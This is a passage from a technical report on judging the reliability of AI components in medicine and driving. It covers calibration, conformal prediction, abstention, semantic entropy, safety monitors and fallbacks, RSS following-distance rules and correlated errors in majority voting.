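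Waymo has not driven enough miles to support a conclusion about deaths, and its main comparisons combine deaths with serious injuries. At the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have been involved in about three deaths over 271 million miles. Even a record of no deaths would put the upper bound on Waymo's death rate at 1.1 per 100 million miles, practically the same as the human average. The national rate also covers motorways and rural roads, while Waymo's comparison covers city surface streets, so the national rate is not a fair benchmark for showing that Waymo is either safer or more dangerous. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) have a related reservation, that the cars travel only on urban roads mapped in advance. Waymo notes that its data include no appreciable snow.

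The total also combines miles from successive software releases, so it is better evidence about the fleet's history than about the current version. The time needed to detect a bad update depends on which outcome it affects. If a release doubled the rate of injury crashes, detecting the change would take roughly 15 million miles of driving, under the conventions used earlier for comparing chatbot versions and with the previous rate treated as known. Waymo's cars drove about 50 million miles between March and June 2026, so this would take about a month. If a release doubled the rate of serious-injury crashes alone, detection would take roughly 900 million miles, or more than four years at the same pace, by which time the company would have replaced that release many times.

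## Estimating the uncertainty of each output and abstaining

A test on a few thousand patients gives one failure rate for all of them, but a doctor looking at a single scan needs to know how far to trust the answer for that scan. Suppose 90% of patients have clear scans, and a classifier is wrong on 0.5% of those scans and 15.5% of the rest. Its average error rate of 2% greatly overstates the risk of error for most patients and greatly understates it for the others. Similarly, a car's average rate of missed pedestrians doesn't show how likely the car is to miss one in fog.

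A component can estimate the uncertainty of each output so that people can treat doubtful outputs differently. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (Eniolade, 2026) cites a review by Campagner and colleagues in which fewer than 4% of healthcare machine-learning studies explicitly addressed uncertainty.

### Calibration

Most classifiers attach a score between 0 and 1 to each answer, and users tend to read it as the probability that the answer is right. Engineers check whether this reading is accurate by grouping test cases by score and comparing the scores in each group with the share of answers that were right. The table shows this comparison for an invented example of a classifier tested on 1,000 scans.

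| Stated confidence | Scans | Right answers | Observed accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 600 | 546 | 91% | 4 points |
| 85% | 200 | 150 | 75% | 10 points |
| 70% | 100 | 60 | 60% | 10 points |
| 55% | 100 | 50 | 50% | 5 points |

This classifier is overconfident at every level. Its expected calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy weighted by the number of scans in each row, is 5.9 percentage points. Developers can correct the confidence afterwards by using cases held back from training to measure how often the classifier is right at each stated confidence. The corrected classifier would then report 91% wherever it used to report 95%. Isotonic regression makes this correction by fitting a rising step function to the held-back results, and Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve.

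A model can rank patients perfectly and still give misleading probabilities. Eniolade trained five models to detect chronic kidney disease from the records of 400 patients at a hospital in India. On the 61 test patients, every model gave each patient with the disease a higher score than any patient without it. Yet one model, a logistic regression, had a calibration error of 34.5 points and labelled 61% of the healthy patients as diseased. Recalibrating it with isotonic regression cut the error to 2.2 points. The choice of correction method matters, because Platt scaling raised another model's error from 3.1 to 30.7 points.

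A confidence score can be well calibrated without being useful. The invented classifier is right on 80.6% of scans. If it reported 80.6% confidence for every scan, it would be perfectly calibrated, but a doctor could not use the score to find the wrong answers.

Calibrated probabilities let a designer weigh one kind of error against another. Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, a report of work in progress, propose a rule for the boxes that a camera-based detector draws around possible objects. The designer states how many false alarms, λ, are worth accepting to avoid one missed object. If a box contains a real object with probability *p*, keeping it adds 1 − p false alarms on average, and dropping it costs λp in the same units. It is therefore worth keeping when

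p ≥ 1 ÷ (1 + λ)

A designer who would accept nine false alarms to avoid one miss keeps every box with a probability of at least 10%. But if only 2% of the boxes marked 10% contain a real object, the designer is accepting 49 false alarms for each object found among them.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction produces a set of possible answers and guarantees that the set will contain the right one in a chosen share of cases. *Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction* (Ries, Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues, 2026) describes a common version, which works with any trained model. Suppose a hospital wants sets that omit the right diagnosis for no more than 10% of skin lesions, and has 99 diagnosed lesions that the developers did not use in training.

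1. Score the calibration cases. The hospital runs the model on all 99 lesions and gives each a score of 1 minus the probability the model assigned to the correct diagnosis. If the model gave the correct diagnosis 95%, the score is 0.05. If it gave it only 15%, the score is 0.85.
2. Take the quantile. The hospital sorts the scores and picks the one in position ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where *n* is the number of calibration cases, α is the error level, and the brackets mean rounding up. Here that is 100 × 0.9, so the hospital takes the 90th smallest score. Suppose it is 0.80.
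3. Output a set. For each new patient, the software lists every diagnosis that would score 0.80 or less, which means every diagnosis with a probability of at least 20%. If the model gives melanoma 55%, a harmless mole 30% and a keratosis 10%, the set contains melanoma and the mole.

This works because, if the new patient is no different in kind from the others, their score for the correct diagnosis is equally likely to take any of the 100 positions when ranked with the 99 calibration scores. In 90 of those positions, the score does not exceed the threshold, so the set contains the correct diagnosis. The share of cases in which the set contains the correct diagnosis, here 90%, is called coverage. This holds whatever the quality of the model, though a poor model will generally produce larger sets for the same coverage.

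The guarantee assumes exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the 100 cases is equally likely. Random draws from one population meet this condition. If a hospital calibrates on last year's patients and then buys a new scanner, or borrows the threshold from another hospital, the new cases may not be exchangeable with the old ones, in which case the guarantee no longer holds.

Even with exchangeable cases, the 90% is an average over all the calibration samples the hospital might have drawn. With 99 calibration cases, the long-run coverage of any one threshold will usually lie between 83% and 95%. *Scaling Full Conformal Image Classifiers* (2026) also cautions that coverage measured in a real deployment can fall below the stated level. In the kidney study, the logistic regression's prediction sets covered 80% of the test patients against a target of 90%. Eniolade attributes this to the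 model's poor calibration, but the guarantee doesn't require calibrated probabilities. With only 60 calibration patients and 61 test patients, chance could plausibly explain the shortfall.

Small error levels require many calibration cases. For an error level of 0.1%, the formula gives the 100th smallest of 99 scores, which doesn't exist, so the software would have to list every diagnosis for every patient. The hospital would need at least 999 cases to avoid this. Conformal prediction therefore doesn't remove the need for large test sets when failures are very rare.

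For vehicles, Ries and colleagues used the method to add margins to the boxes that a detector draws around objects. Four numbers define each box, so allowing a 10% error level for each number guarantees only 60% coverage of the whole box. In tests on three driving datasets, the actual coverage was 69% to 75%. Guaranteeing 90% coverage of the whole box requires an error level of 2.5% per number, which makes the boxes larger. Ries and colleagues reduced their size by using wide margins only for objects that were hard for the detector to locate. The margins can't help when the detector misses a pedestrian, because there is no box to enlarge.

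High coverage doesn't guarantee informative prediction sets. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker, 2025) illustrates this with a yes-or-no diagnosis. A system reaches 90% coverage if it gives a single correct answer to 80% of patients, a single wrong answer to 10%, and "either" to the remaining 10%. It also reaches 90% if it answers "either" for 90% of patients and gives the other 10% a single wrong answer, which makes every definite answer wrong.

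### Average coverage and coverage by group

Suppose a hospital applies the skin-lesion method to 900 patients, 800 with common conditions and 100 with rare ones. The sets contain the right diagnosis for 95% of the patients with common conditions (760 people) and 50% of those with rare ones (50 people). Overall, 810 of the 900 sets contain the right diagnosis, which is the promised 90%, even though the sets miss it for half of the patients with rare conditions.

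Mehrtens and colleagues found a milder version of this pattern in real images when they tested conformal prediction on seven kinds of skin lesion. Overall coverage met the target, but it was above the target for harmless moles and below it for the other six kinds, including melanoma, for which an omission matters most.

The obvious remedy is to calculate a separate threshold for each group. At an error level of 10%, this requires at least nine calibration cases per group, and many more for a stable result. A hospital that wants separate guarantees for seven diagnoses, two sexes and three ranges of skin tone needs cases for 42 groups, and some of the groups for a rare cancer may have almost none. Mehrtens and colleagues add that a hospital with that many labelled images might do better to train the classifier on them.

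When coverage differs between groups, overall coverage also depends on the mix of patients. If patients with rare conditions rose from one-ninth of the total to half, overall coverage would fall from 90% to 72.5%, even if coverage within each group stayed the same. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) tested this with images from 26 domains mixed in varying proportions. The standard method missed its target for some mixtures, while a method designed for the worst domain always met the target, but by a wide margin, which usually means larger prediction sets than necessary.

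### The trade-off in withholding answers

A designer who provides for abstention must decide how much uncertainty to allow. The stricter the rule, the fewer cases the system answers and, if the uncertainty estimate is any good, the smaller the share of errors among them. The invented classifier from the calibration table offers these choices:

| Answer only if stated confidence is at least | Scans answered | Errors among answered scans |
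|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 9% |
| 85% | 80% | 13% |
| 70% | 90% | 16% |
| 55% (every scan) | 100% | 19.4% |

Correcting the calibration would change the numbers in the first column but not the rest of the table, because the scans would stay in the same order of confidence. How well abstention works depends on whether wrong answers tend to get lower confidence than right ones. Even the strictest rule in the table leaves 54 wrong answers, all given with high confidence.

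A 2019 breast-screening study, *Can we reduce the workload of mammographic screening*, used an AI score from 1 to 10 to decide which mammograms radiologists need not read. Skipping those with a score of 5 or less would have reduced the reading workload by 47% but excluded 7% of the true-positive exams. Skipping only those with a score of 1 or 2 would have reduced the workload by 17% and excluded 1% of the true-positive exams.

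*AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, describes a larger study with a separate uncertainty estimate. Sarah Verboom and colleagues in the Netherlands used half of 41,469 screening exams from 2003 to 2018 to choose thresholds and the other half to test the resulting rule. If the AI was certain, it alone decided whether to recall the woman for further tests. Otherwise, two radiologists read the exam as usual.

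| | Two radiologists read every exam | AI decides when certain |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists' reading workload | 100% | 61.9% |
| Women recalled per 1,000 exams | 23.9 | 23.6 |
| Cancers detected per 1,000 exams | 6.7 | 6.6 |

The AI was more accurate on the exams where it was certain. Its AUC, the chance that it scores an exam with cancer higher than one without, was 0.96 on those exams and 0.87 on the others. It was certain but wrong about one cancer that screening had found, an early one in a 52-year-old woman. The two radiologists had disagreed about her, and she was recalled only after arbitration.

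The difference of 0.1 cancers per 1,000 amounts to about two cancers in the half used for testing, so the study can't rule out a modest loss of detection. It was also retrospective, so the AI's decisions affected no patients, and nobody can know what further tests would have found in women whom only the AI would have recalled. Verboom says a prospective trial should come next. The AI would have made about 19% of recalls without a radiologist, although most women prefer at least one radiologist to look at their mammogram.

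Abstention also changes the work of the people who receive the withheld cases. In the Dutch study, younger women with dense breasts were more likely to get an uncertain result, so the radiologists would have read fewer exams, but those exams would have been harder on average. The amount of harm that abstention prevents depends on both the uncertainty estimate and the fallback.

Some researchers have used conformal prediction as an abstention rule, accepting an answer only when the set contains a single diagnosis. Mehrtens and colleagues consider this a mistake, because the coverage guarantee applies to all the sets together and not to the small ones separately. They recommend choosing a confidence threshold that directly guarantees the accuracy of the answered cases. This also requires a lot of data. By the rule of three, a hospital needs about 150 answered cases without an error to show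 that at most 2% of such answers are wrong. If the system answers only one case in ten, the hospital needs about 1,500 calibration cases. In Mehrtens and colleagues' experiments on tissue images, using 10,000 calibration images instead of 1,000 allowed them to guarantee higher accuracy.

### Disagreement between repeated answers

A language model's answer may be several sentences long, and the probability of that exact text is weak evidence of whether its content is right. Semantic entropy instead measures how much repeated answers vary in meaning. The software runs the same question through the model several times, groups the answers by meaning, and applies the entropy formula given earlier to the groups' shares of the answers.

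*Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) gives the example of a model asked for the capital of Canada. Its four answers are "Toronto", "Montreal", "It's Vancouver" and "The answer is Toronto". Two answers mean Toronto and the other two each name a different city, so the entropy of the meanings is 1.5 bits. This is high for four answers and a reason to distrust them.

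The entropy would have been zero if all four answers had been "Ottawa", but also if all four had been "Toronto". The method detects errors that vary from run to run, and *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) says it can detect a subset of hallucinations, called confabulations. An error that the model repeats every time produces no warning. Rewording the question may not expose it either, as Hariprasad found with rephrased exam questions.

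The method also requires the model's answers to the same question to vary. With greedy decoding on deterministic software, every answer is identical, so semantic entropy is always zero. A manufacturer that wants both repeatability and a warning of uncertainty could sample ten answers with ten recorded seeds, which would take roughly ten times as much computation.

Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *From Tokens to Semantics*, measured how often semantic entropy misses hallucinations. They tested four models on questions from seven benchmarks, usually sampling ten answers to each question. On a set of ambiguous general-knowledge questions, 39% of the questions that drew a hallucination had all their answers in one group, so their entropy was zero. On a set of financial summaries, the figure was 99%. With GPT-5.4, the chance that a hallucination had higher semantic entropy than a sound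 answer ranged from 0.48 to 0.62 across the benchmarks, where 0.50 is no better than guessing.

Part of this failure may come from the grouping. Pawar and colleagues grouped answers whose embeddings were similar enough, which can put two summaries in the same group even if they differ in a company name or a figure. For GPT-5.4 on the financial summaries, a variant that keeps the degrees of similarity instead of sorting answers into groups scored 0.75, and the standard method scored 0.49. The answers evidently differed in ways the grouping discarded, so the 99% probably overstates how often the model repeated exactly the same error.

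The same study also measured how evenly the model spread its probability over the most likely tokens, averaged over the ten answers. This can reveal uncertainty even when every answer has the same meaning. With GPT-5.4, the measure scored between 0.56 and 0.81, better than standard semantic entropy on all seven benchmarks. It fails when the model gives a wrong answer both consistently and confidently. Depending on the benchmark, 21% to 56% of the hallucinations that semantic entropy missed had lower token uncertainty than a typical sound answer. No method was best on every benchmark, and none of the benchmarks was medical.

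*VIHD* (2026) adapts semantic entropy to questions about medical images. It samples one set of answers with the image intact and another with parts of the model's internal representation of the image masked, then combines the two sets before calculating the entropy. Comparing the two sets adds information about how much the answers depend on the image.

### Performance estimates for each driving situation

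A car has to act continuously, so it can't stop to compare ten answers. Engineers can instead estimate in advance how well a component performs in each kind of situation, and restrict the car's use where the estimated performance is poor or the estimate is uncertain. In *CUBICS*, Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026) propose a way to do this with data from vehicles in use or from a component running in "shadow mode", where its outputs are recorded but don't control the car.

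CUBICS divides the operational design domain into situations. Two kinds of weather, two levels of wind, and day or night give eight. For each situation the software counts successes and failures, and calculates an expected success rate and an uncertainty:

Expected rate = (successes + 1) ÷ (successes + failures + 2)

Uncertainty = 2 ÷ (successes + failures + 2)

With no data, the expected rate is 50% and the uncertainty is 1. As observations accumulate, the rate approaches the observed share and the uncertainty approaches zero. The added 1 and 2 represent a neutral starting belief, which engineers can change. If the software can't determine which situation the car is in, it divides the evidence between the possible situations. For example, if it estimates an 80% chance of rain and fails to detect an object, it adds 0.8 of a failure to the rainy count and 0.2 to the dry one.

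Herd and colleagues tested a detector on 10,000 images from BDD100K, a public collection of driving scenes. The table shows its recall for people, which is the share of the people pictured that it detected.

| Situation | Detected | Missed | Expected recall | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All situations pooled | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65.3% | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65.0% | 0.0005 |
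| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 58.1% | 0.005 |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25.0% | 0.083 |

The pooled figure looks precise but doesn't show the drop in fog. CUBICS can also combine the situations into an overall estimate, weighted by how often each occurs. This estimate is the same 65.3%, but its uncertainty is about 21 times that of the pooled figure because it accounts for how little is known about the rare situations.

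The fog result depends on only 22 people. If the detections were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from 8% to 45%, still clearly below the recall in clear weather. But several of the 22 may appear in the same image, so one murky photograph could account for many of the misses. Herd and colleagues conclude that engineers should either rule out using the car in such conditions or collect more data in them. They also point out that the count gives every miss equal weight, although missing a nearby pedestrian in plain view is worse than missing a distant one behind a parked car.

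Defining situations more finely describes the road better but leaves less data for each one. Ten yes-or-no conditions make 1,024 situations, most of them with few observations or none. Wrong labels do the most damage where data are scarce, because a few clear-weather successes recorded as fog can noticeably raise the fog estimate. The method also gives old observations the same weight as new ones, so its estimates can become overconfident if performance drifts, and it can't estimate performance in conditions that nobody defined. In a simulation of 5,000 driving cycles, CUBICS recovered the failure rates that Herd and colleagues had built in, but the software was always given the correct situation, so the simulation didn't test how the method divides evidence between situations.

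### Tests under distribution shift

Uncertainty estimates become unreliable when the inputs no longer resemble the test cases, which is when the estimates are most needed. Mehrtens and colleagues trained a tumour classifier on tissue images from three clinics and applied it to images from two others. Conformal coverage met its target at the original clinics but not at the new ones. It also missed the target when they kept the original images but changed the proportion with tumours. Recalibrating on 1,000 images from the new clinics restored the coverage. A hospital can do the same if its pathologists can label that many images for each new site.

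Recalibration can be expensive in other ways. Taylor and colleagues used a relative of conformal prediction that limits the average share of objects a detector misses. With *n* calibration images, it picks the highest confidence threshold for which

(n × measured miss share + 1) ÷ (n + 1) ≤ α

They set α at 20%. A threshold calibrated on clear days missed 28% to 36% of objects at night. Separate thresholds for night conditions brought the share back within 20%, but the detector then raised 43 to 117 false alarms per image, which would make it useless for deciding when to brake. The guarantee holds, but it doesn't improve a detector that performs poorly in the dark. The car must also recognise the conditions to choose the right threshold, and the camera-only weather estimators that Taylor and colleagues tried failed to distinguish fog from other conditions.

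The steepest fall came in the kidney study, in which Eniolade applied the five models, each with its best available calibration, to 97 patients at a hospital in Boston. Calibration error rose from at most 2.2 points to between 68 and 76 points. The conformal sets, which had a coverage target of 90%, covered 80% to 98% of the test patients in India but only 21% to 25% of the patients in Boston.

The logistic regression gave a single diagnosis for each Boston patient and was right for 23.7% of them. That is exactly the share who had kidney disease, as would happen if it labelled everyone as diseased, and nothing in its output indicated a problem. Another model returned an empty set for just over half of the patients because no diagnosis passed the threshold. An empty set can be used as a signal to abstain, but about half of that model's remaining answers were also wrong. Eniolade presents this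 as a stress test, not a validation. Seven of the 24 measurements were missing in Boston and had to be filled in with typical values from India, and the share of patients with the disease was much lower there. A careful hospital would not deploy a model in this way, but if a hospital did, the confidence scores would give its staff no warning.

Detecting that the inputs have changed does not show how much reliability has been lost. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (Lee, 2026) studied eight supply-chain prediction tasks before and during the COVID-19 pandemic. Standard detectors found a shift in all eight. Coverage fell by only 0.1 percentage points on one task and by 77.1 on another, and the strength of the detectors' signal was almost unrelated to the size of the fall. The worst losses tended to occur in models that relied heavily on one input. Engineers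 can check for this before deployment, but the check worked well only for one family of models and gave a false warning for the task that lost 0.1 points. Nobody has shown that it works for medical or driving systems.

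## Designs that limit the harm from a component that is sometimes wrong

A confidence score comes from the same component that makes the errors, and both can fail at once, as they did in the kidney-disease models applied in Boston. Engineers therefore often add a simpler part to keep the AI's errors from causing harm, and base the safety claim on that part.

Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a drone that counts as safe while it stays inside a stated block of airspace. An AI flies it, but a conventional navigation system checks its position and a conventional guidance system takes over if it reaches the boundary. Engineers can specify, trace and test both of those systems in the classical way. Even if the AI flies badly, it can't take the drone outside the block unless this conventional guard also fails. Designers can sometimes change the task to make such a guard possible. A shuttle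 bus on its own fenced track, for instance, doesn't need AI to tell pedestrians from cyclists.

### Insulin doses from a conversation

UpDoc applies a similar division to medicine. It is prescription software that tells adults with type 2 diabetes how much insulin to take, and the FDA cleared it for sale on 23 December 2025. A clinician first enters a treatment plan, including the insulin type, starting and maximum doses, glucose targets and the rule for adjusting the dose. The patient then reports glucose readings, doses taken, meals and symptoms through a phone app, by typing, speaking or connecting a glucose meter.

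The company's summary, which accompanies the clearance letter from the FDA (2025), lists a Conversation Service and a separate Clinical Service among the software's parts and states that UpDoc bases its instructions solely on the clinician's protocol. The company says that large language models converse with patients, but the FDA documents don't name any model. Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026) adds that the company's June 2026 announcement might concern a later clearance. It interprets the design as a conversational layer that turns speech into structured facts and conventional logic that computes the dose. The company's patents fit this interpretation but don't confirm it. Innolitics sells help with FDA applications, so it has an interest in presenting the case as an example for others to follow.

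UpDoc also has an approved plan for future changes. FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* lists changes the company may make without a new application, such as adding languages, types of insulin or ways to enter data. Every change must pass all the regression tests and "maintain deterministic insulin dosing logic". For a given treatment plan and set of readings there is one correct dose, so a tester can compare the system's dose with a fixed expected result even if the wording of the conversation varies.

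The remaining hazard is a wrong input, because deterministic logic will correctly calculate a dose from an incorrect number. Suppose a patient's glucose is 60 mg/dL, which is dangerously low. The patient says "sixty" and the software records 160. The treatment plan aims for 80 to 130 and bases the dose on the average of three morning readings. The other two were 90 and 84. The true average is 78, so the dose should fall, but the recorded average is 111, so the software leaves it unchanged. The software also fails to tell the patient to eat something sweet immediately.

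The FDA documents describe several features that could limit the harm from such an error:

| Feature | How it helps | How harm can still occur |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging several readings | One false high reading is less likely to raise the dose | Averaging can also hide a real low reading |
| Default limit of 20% on each change | One error cannot double the dose | Three increases in a row could take 40 units to 69 |
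| Maximum dose set by the clinician | Repeated increases eventually stop | A dose below the maximum may still be too high for the patient |
| System lock when the patient reports a symptom outside the plan | The dose doesn't rise, and the patient is told to seek medical attention | The software may miss the symptom in the same conversation |
| Clinician review after repeated decreases | A person looks at the case | A false high reading tends to cause increases |
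| Connected glucose meter | The reading doesn't pass through speech | Patients can still report readings by voice |

The symptom lock is not fully independent of the speech recognition that records glucose values. If the software misrecognizes a value because the patient is confused and slurring, it may also miss the words "I feel shaky". Reading the number back and asking the patient to confirm it would be a simple extra check. Innolitics includes confirmations in its sketch of how the product probably works, but the FDA documents don't describe them.

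Even if the software misrecorded only one spoken reading in 1,000, it would store about ten wrong values a day if 10,000 patients each reported one reading daily. By the rule of three, testers would need about 3,000 spoken readings without an error, from speakers like those who will use the product, to rule out a higher rate. The change plan sets "zero tolerance" for differences between imported data and manually entered values. Engineers can verify that a meter sending a number over a data link meets this requirement, but they cannot verify it for speech.

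The company submitted software, cybersecurity and usability tests, but no clinical tests. The public record therefore supports the dose calculation much better than it supports the accuracy of the speech recognition.

### A checker and a fallback

*Safe AI vs Safe use of AI* (Winther and Fredriksen, 2025) describes a more general design for controlling physical processes. Suppose the owner of a chemical plant with a proven controller wants to use AI to run the plant more efficiently. The engineers keep the old controller and add a monitor. In each control cycle, the monitor reads the state of the plant and selects either the AI or the old controller to run the next cycle. It does not check the AI's commands, so the AI can use unusual strategies until the plant approaches a limit.

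If the plant has no other safety system, the engineers must establish three claims:

1. The monitor detects that the plant has left its defined bounds and switches controllers before the plant becomes unsafe.
2. The old controller can keep the plant safe from the state in which it takes over.
3. Neither the AI nor the monitor can prevent the old controller from doing so.

None of these claims depends on the AI being right, but the plant must change slowly enough for the switch to work. Suppose the liquid in a tank can rise by at most 2 centimetres a second, the monitor takes one second to respond, and the old controller takes nine seconds to close the valve. The liquid can rise 20 centimetres in that time, so the monitor's trigger level must be at least that far below the brim. If the liquid could rise by 50 centimetres a second, the margin would have to be 5 metres, which might be more than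 the tank's height.

Many plants already have an independent safety system, such as the one that shuts down a nuclear reactor. Winther and Fredriksen argue that an AI controller's mistakes in such a plant are mainly a reliability problem, because they cause unnecessary shutdowns instead of accidents. The monitor and the old controller keep those shutdowns rare. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a similar arrangement in nuclear power, where a limitation system is meant to keep the plant within bounds before the shutdown system has to act.

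A self-driving car could likewise have a simple radar-based emergency brake behind its complex driving software. Such a brake helps with only some hazards. Bloomfield and Rushby cite tests by the American Automobile Association in which automatic emergency brakes gave some protection against running into the car ahead, but none when cars crossed paths at a junction.

The two systems can also interfere with each other. Suppose the driving software correctly classifies an object as an empty cardboard box and prepares to drive over it. The simple brake detects only an obstruction and stops the car abruptly. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest adding an intermediate safety system that changes lanes early, so that the brake seldom has to act. But the designers then have to make three systems work together without losing the independence that justified having them.

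### A safety envelope for following distance

A safety envelope is a set of limits within which a system can still avoid an accident. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Intel and Mobileye were using in a test fleet by 2019, defines such limits for driving. One of its rules requires a car to keep enough distance to stop if the car ahead brakes abruptly. Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, examine its formula for the minimum distance:

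d = max{0, vᵣρ + ½aρ² + (vᵣ + aρ)² ÷ 2b − v_f² ÷ 2B}

Here vᵣ and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. The rear car might accelerate at up to *a* during that time, and then it brakes at *b* or harder. The front car brakes at no more than *B*. The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before braking, the third gives its braking distance, and the last subtracts the front car's braking distance.

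Suppose both cars travel at 30 metres a second (108 km/h). The rear car responds in half a second, might accelerate at 2 m/s² in the meantime, and can then brake at 5 m/s². The front car can brake at 8 m/s². The minimum distance is

15 + 0.25 + 96.1 − 56.25 = 55.1 metres

If the gap between two cars falls below the safe distance, the rear car must brake. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022) notes that such responses can be harsh, because the rule does not account for comfort or fuel consumption. The driving software can choose its speed and route by any method, as long as a checker enforces the distance. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) gives a formal proof that, under the rule's assumptions, the cars keep enough distance to stop before colliding. Such a proof is feasible because the rule is a short formula, while the driving software may contain millions of learned numbers.

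Koopman and colleagues nevertheless found that the original formula can miss a collision, because it compares only where the two cars come to rest. Suppose the rear car can brake at 8 m/s² and the front car at 5 m/s², with the other figures unchanged. The formula gives a minimum distance of zero, since the rear car needs less room to stop. But the front car starts braking half a second earlier, and the rear car closes in by 2.9 metres before their speeds match, so the cars collide if they start any closer than that. Koopman and colleagues add a term to the formula to cover such cases.

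A harder problem is that the car must measure or assume every number in the formula. Wet brakes, worn tyres, a downhill slope or a bend can reduce its braking. If the rear car in the first example can brake at only 3 m/s², it needs a gap of 119 metres instead of 55. If its sensors measure the front car's speed as 30 m/s when it is really 25 m/s, it will treat a 55-metre gap as safe when it needs 72. Assuming the worst for every number would be safer, but the car would leave such large gaps that few people would want to use it. A patch of ice can also change the numbers after braking has begun.

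Koopman and colleagues propose dividing the operational design domain into small parts, such as flat, dry roads and icy hills, each with its own limits. Engineers would then prove the rule for each part where they can. The uncertainty would shift to whether the car has correctly recognised which part it is in.

*VLM-CASE* (2026) instead adds distance when visibility is poor:

Extra distance = (d₀ + τv)(1 − o)ᵅ

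The visibility score *o* runs from 0 (nothing visible) to 1 (perfect), v is the car's speed, and d₀, τ and α are settings that engineers choose. With d₀ at 2 metres, τ at 0.5 seconds and α at 1, a car travelling at 30 metres a second adds 8.5 metres of extra distance when the score is 0.5. The design uses a vision-language model, an AI that takes images as well as text, to adapt the limits to the conditions. If the model mistakes fog for clear air, the extra distance disappears. The formula is still easy to verify, but its result depends on another component that is sometimes wrong.

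### Shared perception and the lack of a safe state

Bloomfield and Rushby criticize RSS and similar proposals because the checker uses the same picture of the surroundings as the driving software. If the perception software misses a pedestrian, neither the planned route nor the check of that route accounts for her, so the checker can't protect her.

Detecting a person isn't always enough to avoid hitting them. In March 2018 an Uber test car in Arizona killed a woman who was walking her bicycle. Its radar had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software switched several times between classifying her as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Because of these changes, it never worked out where she was heading. A distance rule that relied on the same tracking would have had no reliable path to check.

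Separate sensors or separate perception software would make the checker more independent. The checker's task could also be simpler. The driving software has to work out whether an object is a cyclist and where she is looking, but the checker could treat every object as an obstacle and put a generous margin around it. Bloomfield and Rushby think this should improve safety, though they warn that it is hard to assure and that differences between the two models of the road can produce false alarms.

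Even a perfect checker needs something safe to switch to. A railway signalling system can set its signals to stop when it detects a fault, and a stationary train is usually safe. An aircraft in flight cannot stop, and a car that stops in a fast lane may cause a collision. Stopping can also endanger people outside the car. Bloomfield and Rushby mention dozens of reports from San Francisco of robotaxis getting in the way of emergency responders.

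Patients often have no safe state either. When UpDoc locks, it prevents a dangerous increase in the dose, but keeping the old dose may be dangerous if the patient's glucose is already low, and giving no insulin may be dangerous if it is high. The fallback is safe only if the patient can reach a clinician in time. The same applies when a low confidence score triggers the fallback, because someone still has to decide how to treat the patient.

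### Voting and shared errors

Another approach is to run several AI components and use the majority answer. Suppose three components each answer a yes-or-no question wrongly in 5% of cases. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least two are wrong is

3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.7%

If three components are each wrong 5% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote is wrong in only about 0.7% of cases. Suppose instead that they share a fifth of their errors, perhaps because they learned from similar data. All three are then wrong together in 1% of cases. In the other 99%, each is independently wrong about 4.04% of the time, which makes the majority wrong in about another 0.5% of all cases. The total is about 1.5%, twice the rate with independent errors.

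| Share of each component's errors common to all | Majority of three wrong | Majority of five wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| One-fifth | 1.5% | 1.1% |
| Half | 2.7% | 2.5% |
| All | 5% | 5% |

Adding components reduces independent errors but not shared ones. Three copies of the same frozen classifier, given the same scan, belong in the bottom row.

Different language models often make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, against 33% if they had picked at random. In a second comparison of 349 models on questions with up to ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same basic design chose the same wrong option more often.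 More accurate models also made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

This measure doesn't show how often two models fail on the same question, because it covers only questions that both got wrong. A tempting wrong option or a mistake in the answer key could also lead models to the same answer. Whatever the cause, this agreement is harmful for a majority vote, because matching wrong answers can outvote a right one.

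*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested majority voting among 15 models. The majority answer was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, but voting does not identify which one. When models failed on a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Part of the vote's poor result could come from counting weak and strong models' answers equally. A hospital could do better by weighting the votes if it had reliable evidence of which models are best at the task.

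AI models' errors are also correlated in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared predictions from GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. The correlation between human forecasters' errors is typically 0.1 to 0.3. Some correlation is unavoidable when every forecaster faces the same surprising event, so not all of the 0.77 comes from shared flaws in the models.

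None of these tests involved scans or road scenes, so their figures can't be used to calculate failure rates for a hospital or a car. They are still a reason not to start by assuming that components fail independently. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that diverse components generally work better than one, and that groups of perception systems have proved more reliable than their individual members. Like Butler and Finelli, they object to multiplying failure rates as if the failures were independent, because no feasible test can confirm the result. Some situations are hard for every system. Bloomfield and Rushby mention an accident in San Francisco in which a human driver's car threw a pedestrian under a Cruise robotaxi, and ask whether any test set would have included that.

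### Human review has an error rate too

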